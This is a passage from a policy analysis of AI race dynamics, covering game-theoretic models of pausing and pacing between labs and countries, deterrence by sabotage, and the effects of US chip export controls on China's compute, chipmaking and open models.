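Companies can also race for so long that they destroy the equilibrium that would have ended the race. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year and the companies discount future profits at 15% a year. If they are so far above the threshold that catching up would take more than about 3.2 years, they will race rather than pause, because a long pause gives up growth without removing the danger soon enough.

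The model's most doubtful assumption is that the threshold moves at a fixed speed. If researchers learn more about safety from stronger AI systems, as Amodei argues, slowing capabilities would also slow the threshold, and pacing would achieve less than the model implies.

#### Hidden progress

Two companies can keep each other to a slower pace if each threatens to race when it catches the other racing. But companies use new models internally before releasing them, so one might race undetected for some time. It would then keep the lead it had gained, because its rival could at best match its speed.

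An agreement can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With the same growth and discount rates and g at 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about six months if the hazard is 5.5% a year, one year if it is 6%, and nearly six years if it is 10%. Above 15%, pacing can survive any delay. Inspection therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to justify restraint. The independent evaluators that Amodei proposes placing inside companies would help by revealing progress before a model's release.

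### Trust and the speed of detection

Earlier in the year, the same economists studied a starker choice in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In their model, a company that stops can never restart, and only further progress is dangerous, so the risk ends once both companies have stopped.

Each company prefers to stop once the hazard is at least as high as the rate at which further progress would raise its profits if its rival stood still. If progress would raise profits by 50% a year, for example, the company prefers to stop once the hazard reaches 50% a year. When both companies are rational, know this about each other and immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and stop too.

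If one company stops and its rival learns of it late, the rival pulls ahead in the meantime and the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race until disaster strikes.

Mistrust makes this worse. Suppose each company fears that the other is a type that never stops, whatever it sees. There are then three zones of trust:

- With low trust, the companies always race and disaster is certain.
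- With medium trust, they may stop together at an agreed time or race forever, because neither will stop first.
- With high trust, a company may gain by stopping first. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the minimum for this zone, the probability that two rational companies race forever is at most one quarter.

Faster detection gives a company more reason to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow. But if two companies have agreed to stop, it also gives each more reason to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, because confirmation will not take long.

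In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If their unit of time is a year, faster detection has these effects:

| Average time to detect a stop | What the companies can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Stop together, or race forever |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Only race |
| Less than about 7 months | Gain by stopping first |

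Cutting detection time from three years to one would therefore destroy an agreement, though cutting it to three months would make the agreement possible again. The exact times mean little, because the example assumes very low trust and a hazard of 100% a year. In practice, if two countries agree to stop on the same day but inspections take months, each has a reason to wait for the first inspection report before stopping. They could reduce this temptation by slowing down in small steps, so that neither gains much by taking a step last.

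A warning about danger may also fail to slow a rival. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which existing AI stays dangerous even after development stops. Companies then care about how much further progress would add to the danger. If the danger is already high but further progress wouldn't increase it, they race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. An adviser who hopes alarming evidence will restrain a rival should ask whether it shows that stopping would still help.

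### When countries would choose to pause

Governments weigh military and political advantages as well as profit. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two governments deciding whether to accelerate AGI development. A country gains A if it develops AGI first and B if it comes second. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c that represents catastrophic risk.

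A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12. When c is below 12, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Holding back together is also an equilibrium when c is above 12.

In this model, however, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate, even if c is enormous. Once one accelerates, both bear c in full, and the other adds nothing to the danger by accelerating too.

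*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, the danger depends on which country wins, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. Pausing here means developing as safely as possible, so a country that pauses can still win. One country's restraint therefore reduces the danger even if the other races.

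The next table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race. The harm from a catastrophe is a multiple of the value of winning safely. In the last column, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe | Countries level | One country well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
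| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The effect of a long lead depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If catastrophe is five times as bad, a long lead removes the equilibrium in which both sides race. If it is only twice as bad, the follower races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to win. In that case, a leader could be badly wrong to assume that its restraint will reassure its rival.

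Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would move them down the table. They cite polls, open letters, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, which revoked its predecessor's main order on AI safety. Two of the paper's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

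Restraint may become harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn returns from AI while the race continues. In the earlier example, suppose c is 8, so that accelerating is worth 4 more than it costs. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries can keep holding back if each earns at least 0.44 more per round by doing so than by accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 4. In practice, the faster strategy may earn more even before AGI arrives, because customers pay for better models.

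### Do the reasons for racing defeat it?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence undermines itself, because the conditions that would give the winner a decisive military advantage would also make the race more dangerous. Superintelligence would have to arrive in a sudden jump, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, but a sudden jump would also leave the least time to learn how to control it. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and a country about to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack first.

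Keeping an AI project secret doesn't solve the problem of how rivals will respond. Rivals can keep pace if their spies get into the project, and they have more reason to use force if their spies can't.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a game in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same, and even weak verification could provide that much confidence.

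But another of their examples leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States believes that developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it doesn't develop superintelligence, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore develops superintelligence. The trust dilemma depends on how much worse a race is judged to be than a rival's victory, which the two premises of the racing argument don't settle.

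Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that solving alignment would still leave the dangers of misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI. The laws and agreements needed to address these dangers take time. Racing also weakens safety research, because if development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability.

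Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign each country a payoff of 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma, so the case against racing depends on influencing the rival. With these numbers, restraint is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the rival holds back by more than about 33 percentage points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing does make opponents more likely to race, but they leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will. They also think catastrophe may be worse than their payoffs suggest, which would favor restraint.

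None of this applies to a government that wants faster AI for economic growth or a modest military advantage. Such a government doesn't expect a sudden, decisive jump, so it can reject the premises that make the race dangerous.

#### A rival that races regardless

The most serious reply is that a rival may race no matter how great the danger is. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), countries race and deploy AI as if the risk did not exist, even if the catastrophe would be enormous. The RAND model shows how this can happen. If a country will suffer a harm whether or not it joins the race, that harm cannot affect its decision to join.

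The reply assumes that joining the race adds little danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if only the rival races and 40% if both do. The second country must decide whether a better chance of winning is worth ten percentage points of added risk. The increase could be large if each country cuts safety further as the other gets closer, as in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, or small if the rival is already racing as recklessly as it can.

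Two-country models also leave out everyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, and warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. Few of those programs have anything like the compute of a leading American or Chinese lab, so their warning is a stronger argument against a very long slowdown than against a short one.

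### Sabotage as a response

A rival that can't win a race may try to stop it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would expect rivals to use cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centers to disable any project that seemed likely to give it dominance. Fudenberg and Koh describe this arrangement as a way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

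The threat of attack reduces the expected value of a lead. If a country is eight months ahead and racing brings a 30% chance of an attack that would set it back by twelve months, its expected lead is only 4.4 months, even before counting the damage from a wider conflict. A country that values its lead would then have a reason to keep its progress below the level that would provoke an attack.

This kind of deterrence requires both sides to know roughly where that level is. The attacker must also be able to see the project and reach its data centers. Secret or widely dispersed computing weakens the threat. Rapid progress inside existing data centers also weakens it, because such progress gives satellites little to observe. A government that fears it will soon lose the ability to strike may do so early and on poor evidence.

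Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might judge a limited strike less dangerous than letting a rival finish. They cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. War games can reveal possible responses, but they are weak evidence of how likely those responses are, because players don't face the consequences of a real war. The leading country should still plan for sabotage, because it might not get better evidence before an attack.

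### Whether declaring a race creates one

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to race to AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Advocates of American leadership had already given rivals reasons to worry. Katzke and Futerman cite an essay Amodei published a month earlier, which called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

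A declaration can provoke a race by changing what a rival expects, which matters most when mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. It can also strengthen those at home who want fewer limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how governments and companies use the fear of losing to argue against safety rules. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it never became law.

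Abiri's examples show that people use the race as an argument, but they don't show that this argument caused the race. In 2017, seven years before the commission's recommendation, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Roussel and colleagues recount that critics of a proposed ban on superintelligence also point to a Chinese company, Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement shows what Alibaba planned while American companies were racing, so it is little evidence of what Alibaba would do if they slowed down.

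The calls for pacing in 2026 are a test in the other direction. In January, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These are the preferences of people in a trust dilemma. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea. Critics warned that government intervention could protect the largest companies from competition.

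Washington's response dealt more with safety than with speed. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the pace of development. In Gan's model, such an accord can reduce risk but does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by speeding up as before.

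The accord also gives Beijing no slowdown to match. China could keep racing without breaking any understanding, and American officials could not learn from this whether it would reciprocate a slowdown. A limited, visible American slowdown with a stated condition for continuing it would be a clearer test. Chinese leaders would know what response the United States wanted, and both sides could see whether it came.

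### Missile defense in the 1960s

The nuclear arms race is a rare case in which we can examine such responses in hindsight. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. American planners feared that it would weaken their ability to retaliate. The United States developed missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets, so that an attack could overwhelm the defenses. It deployed the first in 1970, and the Soviet Union deployed its own a few years later.

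Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, described this kind of sequence in a 1967 speech. He said that each side reacted to the weapons the other had or might build, and that these reactions fueled the arms race. In the same speech, he announced a limited American missile defense, which shows that understanding the pattern was not enough to avoid it.

The United States also reacted partly to a missile defense that did not exist. American analysts disagreed for years about a second Soviet system, near Tallinn, which some thought was a large missile defense but which turned out to be a defense against aircraft. AI developers who hide their progress make the same mistake more likely, because a cautious rival may prepare for the most capable model it can imagine.

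Historians and strategists have questioned how much each side in the arms race was reacting to the other. American military planners wanted multiple warheads partly so that they could hit more targets without buying more missiles. Engineers could also adapt the technology that released several satellites from one rocket. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in the 1970s that American forecasts had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and that American spending on strategic weapons had been falling. In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress that the Soviet Union had kept building whether the United States built or cut.

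In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defenses. If Soviet defenses had been the only reason for putting multiple warheads on missiles, the United States could have stopped doing so, but it continued. An accompanying agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on adding warheads within the launcher limit.

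A similar agreement on AI might limit the compute used to train new models but let both countries run unlimited copies of existing ones. Each could then respond to the other's growing number of AI agents by adding more of its own. Negotiators would need to limit the ways the countries had already responded to each other, as well as the activity that first provoked those responses.

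## Estimating what export controls do to the lead and to the spread of AI

Export controls directly limit a rival's speed by cutting off something it needs, whereas racing and pacing leave the rival free to choose its own speed. Since 2022, the United States has used export controls mainly to restrict China's supply of AI chips.

Chip controls widen the lead by denying the target compute that it would otherwise have bought, but they also narrow it by helping the target's own chipmakers, whose customers can no longer buy better foreign chips. The controls also give the target's government a stronger reason to subsidize its chip industry.

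Export controls reduce a country's compute before it can make up the loss with its own chips. A ban takes effect within months, or once stockpiles run out, while a chip industry takes years to build.

### Short and long contests

Suppose a country buys 100 units of AI compute abroad each year and makes 20 at home, and its own production grows by 20% a year. Controls then cut its imports to 30 units, but its production grows by 50% a year instead. With these invented figures, its yearly supply of new compute changes as follows:

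| Year | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 50 |
| 3 | 129 | 75 |
| 5 | 141 | 131 |
| 6 | 150 | 182 |
| 8 | 172 | 372 |

Over the first three years, the controls halve the country's supply of new compute. From the sixth year it gets more than it would have without them, and by the end of the eighth it has received more in total. The controls therefore increase the leader's advantage in compute if the decisive stage of AI development comes within three years, but reduce it if that stage comes in ten.

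The turning point depends on how fast domestic production grows under the controls. If it grows 30% a year, yearly supply overtakes what it would have been without the controls in the ninth year. If it grows 20% a year, the rate before the controls, yearly supply never catches up. Controls on chipmaking tools therefore matter as much as controls on chips. A ban on chips alone gives domestic makers a protected market, and a ban on tools makes it harder for them to supply it.

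Much of the disagreement about chip controls is about how soon advanced AI will arrive. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the controls' effectiveness depends on whether transformative AI is two to three years away or a decade or more. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* uses Sullivan and Feldman's scenarios to argue that looser controls may make sense if superintelligence is not close.

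In a long contest, a chip ban can undermine itself, because it gives the rival a reason to end the dependence on foreign chips that the ban is meant to exploit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while lenient controls let the rival keep evading them.

### US chip controls since 2022

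This outline draws on *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS; McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*; and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on selling China AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, and on tools for making advanced chips |
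| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips and tools |
| December 2024 | Further tightening, including a ban on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips |
| March 2025 | Dozens more Chinese organizations on the trade blacklist |
| December 2025 | Announcement that Nvidia may sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there |
| November 2026 | License requirement for chips in foreign data centers that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, and for chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |

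The H200 decision greatly relaxed export controls. McGuire calculates that the chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip that Nvidia could previously sell in China. If Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than its own industry could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies bought far fewer, largely because their own government stopped them. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing was preparing that month to allow limited purchases to ease a shortage of training chips. The first deliveries followed in August under case-by-case import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026)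 adds that the American licenses were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Assuming $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, less than 3% of the three million in McGuire's scenario.

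Beijing's motives are disputed. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. But China kept refusing most deliveries after Washington offered the H200. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. The continued refusals fit Feldgoise's explanation better, although China may also have hoped for something more powerful than the H200.

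Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them. China's import restrictions therefore now have some of the effect that American controls had, because they reserve customers for domestic chipmakers. Lifting the American controls might not remove the incentive they created to make chips in China.

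### What the controls slowed

Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, concluded in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that the controls had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese companies from building AI data centers abroad, but had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

Miller's case on chipmaking rests on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2018 the United States began urging the Netherlands not to sell them to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019. He thinks it would then have bought many more and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC of Taiwan.

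SMIC still got further than American officials expected. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer SMIC processor, although the controls were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometers (smaller numbers mean denser circuits). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC had used older machines to print each complex pattern in several simpler steps, which is more expensive. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* estimates that SMIC's next, 5-nanometer-class process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and produces about a third as many usable chips per batch.

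#### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes vary widely. The US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei would make 200,000 in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 for that year, the same number McGuire used as a deliberately aggressive assumption.

| Source | Huawei's AI chips, 2025 | Huawei's AI chips, 2026 | Compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 |
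|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

The last column varies much less than the others because Nvidia makes more chips than Huawei and each is far more powerful. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which first shipped in 2022. By its measure, Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia will make 23 million. The gap in real performance is probably larger, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

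Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. As Chinese memory production grows, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips becomes the main limit, and Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to close the gap this decade.

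A comparison with Nvidia's total output overstates how much compute China has lost to the controls, because China would never have bought everything Nvidia made. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, and believes these sales made up more than 9% of the compute it produced. If China still bought 9–25% of Nvidia's output, it would get roughly 2 to 6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, at least twice what Huawei will make. On these figures, the controls have reduced China's supply this year even if Huawei would have made no AI chips without them.

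This estimate leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips, legal imports and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, all of which make the loss smaller. It also assumes that Beijing would have allowed the purchases. But on this estimate, China still appears to be in the early rows of the yearly supply table, where controls leave the target with less.

#### Data centers

Epoch AI's November 2026 comparison of data centers supports the same conclusion. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements.

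The largest data center in the world had about that capacity in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. Horinger was therefore two years behind when its latest building began operating in August 2026. A company can train bigger models with more chips in one place, so the comparison matters most for training. It is a weaker guide to how many people China's many smaller data centers can serve.

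Horinger does not show what China can build alone, either. Epoch AI thinks it uses Huawei's 910B and 910C chips. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, and its memory from South Korea. TSMC made about two million processors for Huawei before discovering that Huawei had ordered them through shell companies.

#### Why the models kept up

Chinese models trail American ones by less than China's shortage of chips would suggest. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months, while Nvidia's output is 25 times Huawei's. Distillation and other spillovers partly explain this, as do gaps in the controls. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. A lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have taken place in data centers outside China.

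RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about DeepSeek, which said in December 2024 that it had trained a model comparable to GPT-4 for $5.6 million. The paper attributes part of DeepSeek's success to legal sales of chips almost as good as the banned ones, to smuggling, and to slow rule changes that gave companies time to stockpile. On this view, DeepSeek succeeded under controls with gaps, so its success doesn't show what controls without those gaps would do.

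The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad will test this explanation. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year while distillation continues as before, rented foreign chips were probably important. If the gap stays the same, chips may limit Chinese model quality less than American officials think.

Export controls seem to have had more effect on how many customers Chinese companies can serve than on how capable their models are. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in 2025. Zhipu AI cut daily new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of the earlier number after demand overwhelmed its servers, according to Asia Society. The controls may therefore do more to preserve the American advantage in running large numbers of AI agents than to keep Chinese models behind.

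### What China would have built anyway

A report that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips has risen from 20% to 40% sounds like a doubling of output, but the share can double without any increase:

| Situation | Domestic chips | Imported chips | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Imports fall, output unchanged | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Output doubles, imports fall slightly | 40 | 60 | 40% |

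In the second row, the controls have halved China's supply and its chipmakers have gained nothing. In the third, China has as many chips as before and twice the capacity to make them. The share alone can't distinguish these cases, so an adviser needs figures for domestic output and total supply, both measured in compute.

The market research firm TrendForce projected that domestic chips would take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites this projection as evidence of a shift to local suppliers. Some of the rise comes from real growth, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double this year, but some is probably due to low imports. A third of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 also depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, so a "domestic" chip may not be evidence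 of self-sufficiency.

#### The trend before the controls

China began its current push for chip self-sufficiency in 2014, eight years before the main American export controls, and has since spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on it. Not everything the push has achieved is therefore due to the controls. The government wanted domestic firms to supply 70% of China's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied only about 30%.

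CSIS argues that the controls overcame Chinese companies' reluctance to buy inferior local products, which subsidies had not done. Once the companies feared losing access to foreign products, they had a reason to buy Chinese ones and to help their suppliers improve.

The best evidence for this comes from chipmaking equipment. Chinese suppliers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, despite years of state support. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. Many American toolmakers were still increasing their sales to China, so falling imports probably don't fully explain the rise.

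If earlier policy would have added one percentage point a year from 2021, the share would have reached roughly 14–19% by 2025. That leaves 16 to 21 points for the controls and other changes, including new government orders to buy Chinese. If subsidies alone would have doubled the share, it would have reached 20–30%, leaving only 5 to 15 points. CSIS also thinks that much of the growth was in equipment for older kinds of chips, which contributes little to AI. The controls very likely sped up Chinese toolmaking, but the size of their effect on AI chips is much less certain.

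Asia Society accepts that China has spent heavily but rejects the claim that the controls backfired. It argues that China already wanted self-sufficiency and that the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse hardware at a critical time. This is compatible with CSIS's account if Asia Society is describing the next few years and CSIS the longer run.

#### Evidence from individual companies

Economists can estimate the effects of export controls more reliably when similar companies face different rules. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule on goods that could help China's military. The US government drafted a list of 77 product categories and removed 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only products removed from the list.

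The restricted group's imports of these products from the United States fell by about 90%. Relative to the comparison group, the restricted group's spending on research and development rose by 49% and its patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the same technologies. The effects grew over time, as the argument about long contests predicts.

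These results show that controls can stimulate innovation, but not that the target ends up with better technology than it would have had without them. They are based on patent applications, which don't always lead to working products. The government also chose which products to remove partly for their lower military value, so the two groups of firms may have differed in other ways. And unlike the chip controls, the rule did not cut a whole industry off from its most important tools.

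*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) instead examines the finances of firms on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies generally need a license to supply. Listing reduced a Chinese firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%, but did not significantly affect its solvency. The data do not show whether listed firms moved business to new affiliates, so part of the measured loss may be business that moved rather than disappeared.

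A firm can shrink and innovate more at the same time. If the chip industry responds the same way, controls reduce what China can make or buy today while increasing its effort to make better chips later. An adviser most needs to know how many years pass before the second effect outweighs the first, but neither study estimates this.

#### Costs to the leader

Controls can also weaken the country that imposes them. Crosignani, Han and colleagues, in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, found that affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that these suppliers did not find replacement customers in the next three years, while the Chinese firms they had supplied turned to local producers. Lower revenue could reduce research spending, although a CSIS study of thirty firms, cited by Abiri, found no harm to innovation.

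This cost is probably small for AI chips now. Nvidia executive Colette Kress told analysts that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect its revenue from the loss of Chinese sales. When chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another buyer, often an American AI company. If demand fell, the controls would cost Nvidia more.

### Open models, efficient methods and chip exports

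Export controls may also affect diffusion, the spread of AI capability to more actors. A company short of chips may publish its models' weights so that customers can run them on their own hardware, and may look for methods that need less compute. Both responses make AI easier for everyone else to use.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this question. They counted how often developers on GitHub, a website for sharing software, copied projects related to language models before and after four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week in the group they associate with China, compared with 0.012 in the American group.

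The difference is real but small, about one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks. Jin and colleagues also identified each group by the time of day, which would count many developers in Europe and India as Chinese. Above all, the study measured software copying rather than model releases, so it documents more interest in open AI tools around the time of the controls but doesn't show that the controls led Chinese companies to publish their weights.

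Those companies had other reasons to do so. China's government promoted open-source software in its five-year plan for 2021–2025, before the main controls were imposed. A developer that is behind can also attract users by giving its model away. Controls may have strengthened these motives, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests, but how much is a matter of opinion.

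At least one well-documented case connects export controls to efficient methods. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the first controls, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named chip bans as the company's main problem, so DeepSeek had a strong reason to economize. Jin and colleagues found that after 2022, the number of Chinese papers on efficient AI rose relative to the number of American ones. But they compared the number of papers, not the share of each country's AI papers that were about efficiency, so the rapid growth of Chinese AI research could explain some of the increase.

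When DeepSeek publishes a method, its competitors can use it too. American labs can apply it with many more chips than DeepSeek has, so it may do little to reduce the American lead, even as it makes AI more accessible to smaller companies and poorer countries. Jin and colleagues find that researchers in the United States and China already refer to Chinese open models at similar rates.

So far, controls seem to have held back Chinese chip exports rather than encouraged them. When Miller wrote in 2025, the only announced deal for a Huawei AI installation abroad involved 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government had retracted it. China has too few chips for its own needs, and Asia Society warns that selling it H200s could free Huawei's chips for export. Looser controls would then spread Chinese hardware sooner. In a longer contest, the effect of controls on exports could reverse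 if Chinese industry produces more chips than China needs.

#### Open models outside China

Chinese open models have influenced some American decisions. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese open models. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2026 statement by Nvidia and other companies that American leadership depends partly on widely used open models.

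This is evidence that Amazon's Ergo was a response to Chinese models, but not that export controls led to those models being open. They might have been open anyway. The case that controls led to Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published in October, is even weaker. Mistral has released open-weight models since 2023, before Chinese ones became prominent, so it would probably have released another without the controls.

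### Controls as a reason for other countries to build their own

Restrictions on a rival can also alarm friendly countries that depend on the same supplier. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes this as part of a system that works like licensing, although the government calls its framework voluntary.

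An interruption of less than three weeks gives foreign governments and companies a reason to want a model that Washington can't switch off. For now, we can only infer from their incentives that it changed what they built, and several programs were already under way. The European Commission, for example, announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centers in February 2025, sixteen months before the withdrawal. Better evidence would be a program whose founding documents cite the withdrawal, or a budget that grew soon after June in a country that relied heavily on Anthropic's models. Governments and companies are likely to buy a second supplier's service or download an open model first, because both are much cheaper than training a frontier model.

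American satellite rules show how such a response can develop. In 1999 the United States began regulating commercial satellite exports as strictly as weapons exports, after American companies had shared technical information with China while investigating failed rocket launches. European manufacturers then designed satellites without the restricted American parts and advertised them as free of American controls. The United States returned most commercial satellites to looser rules in 2014, but by then its competitors could build satellites without American parts.

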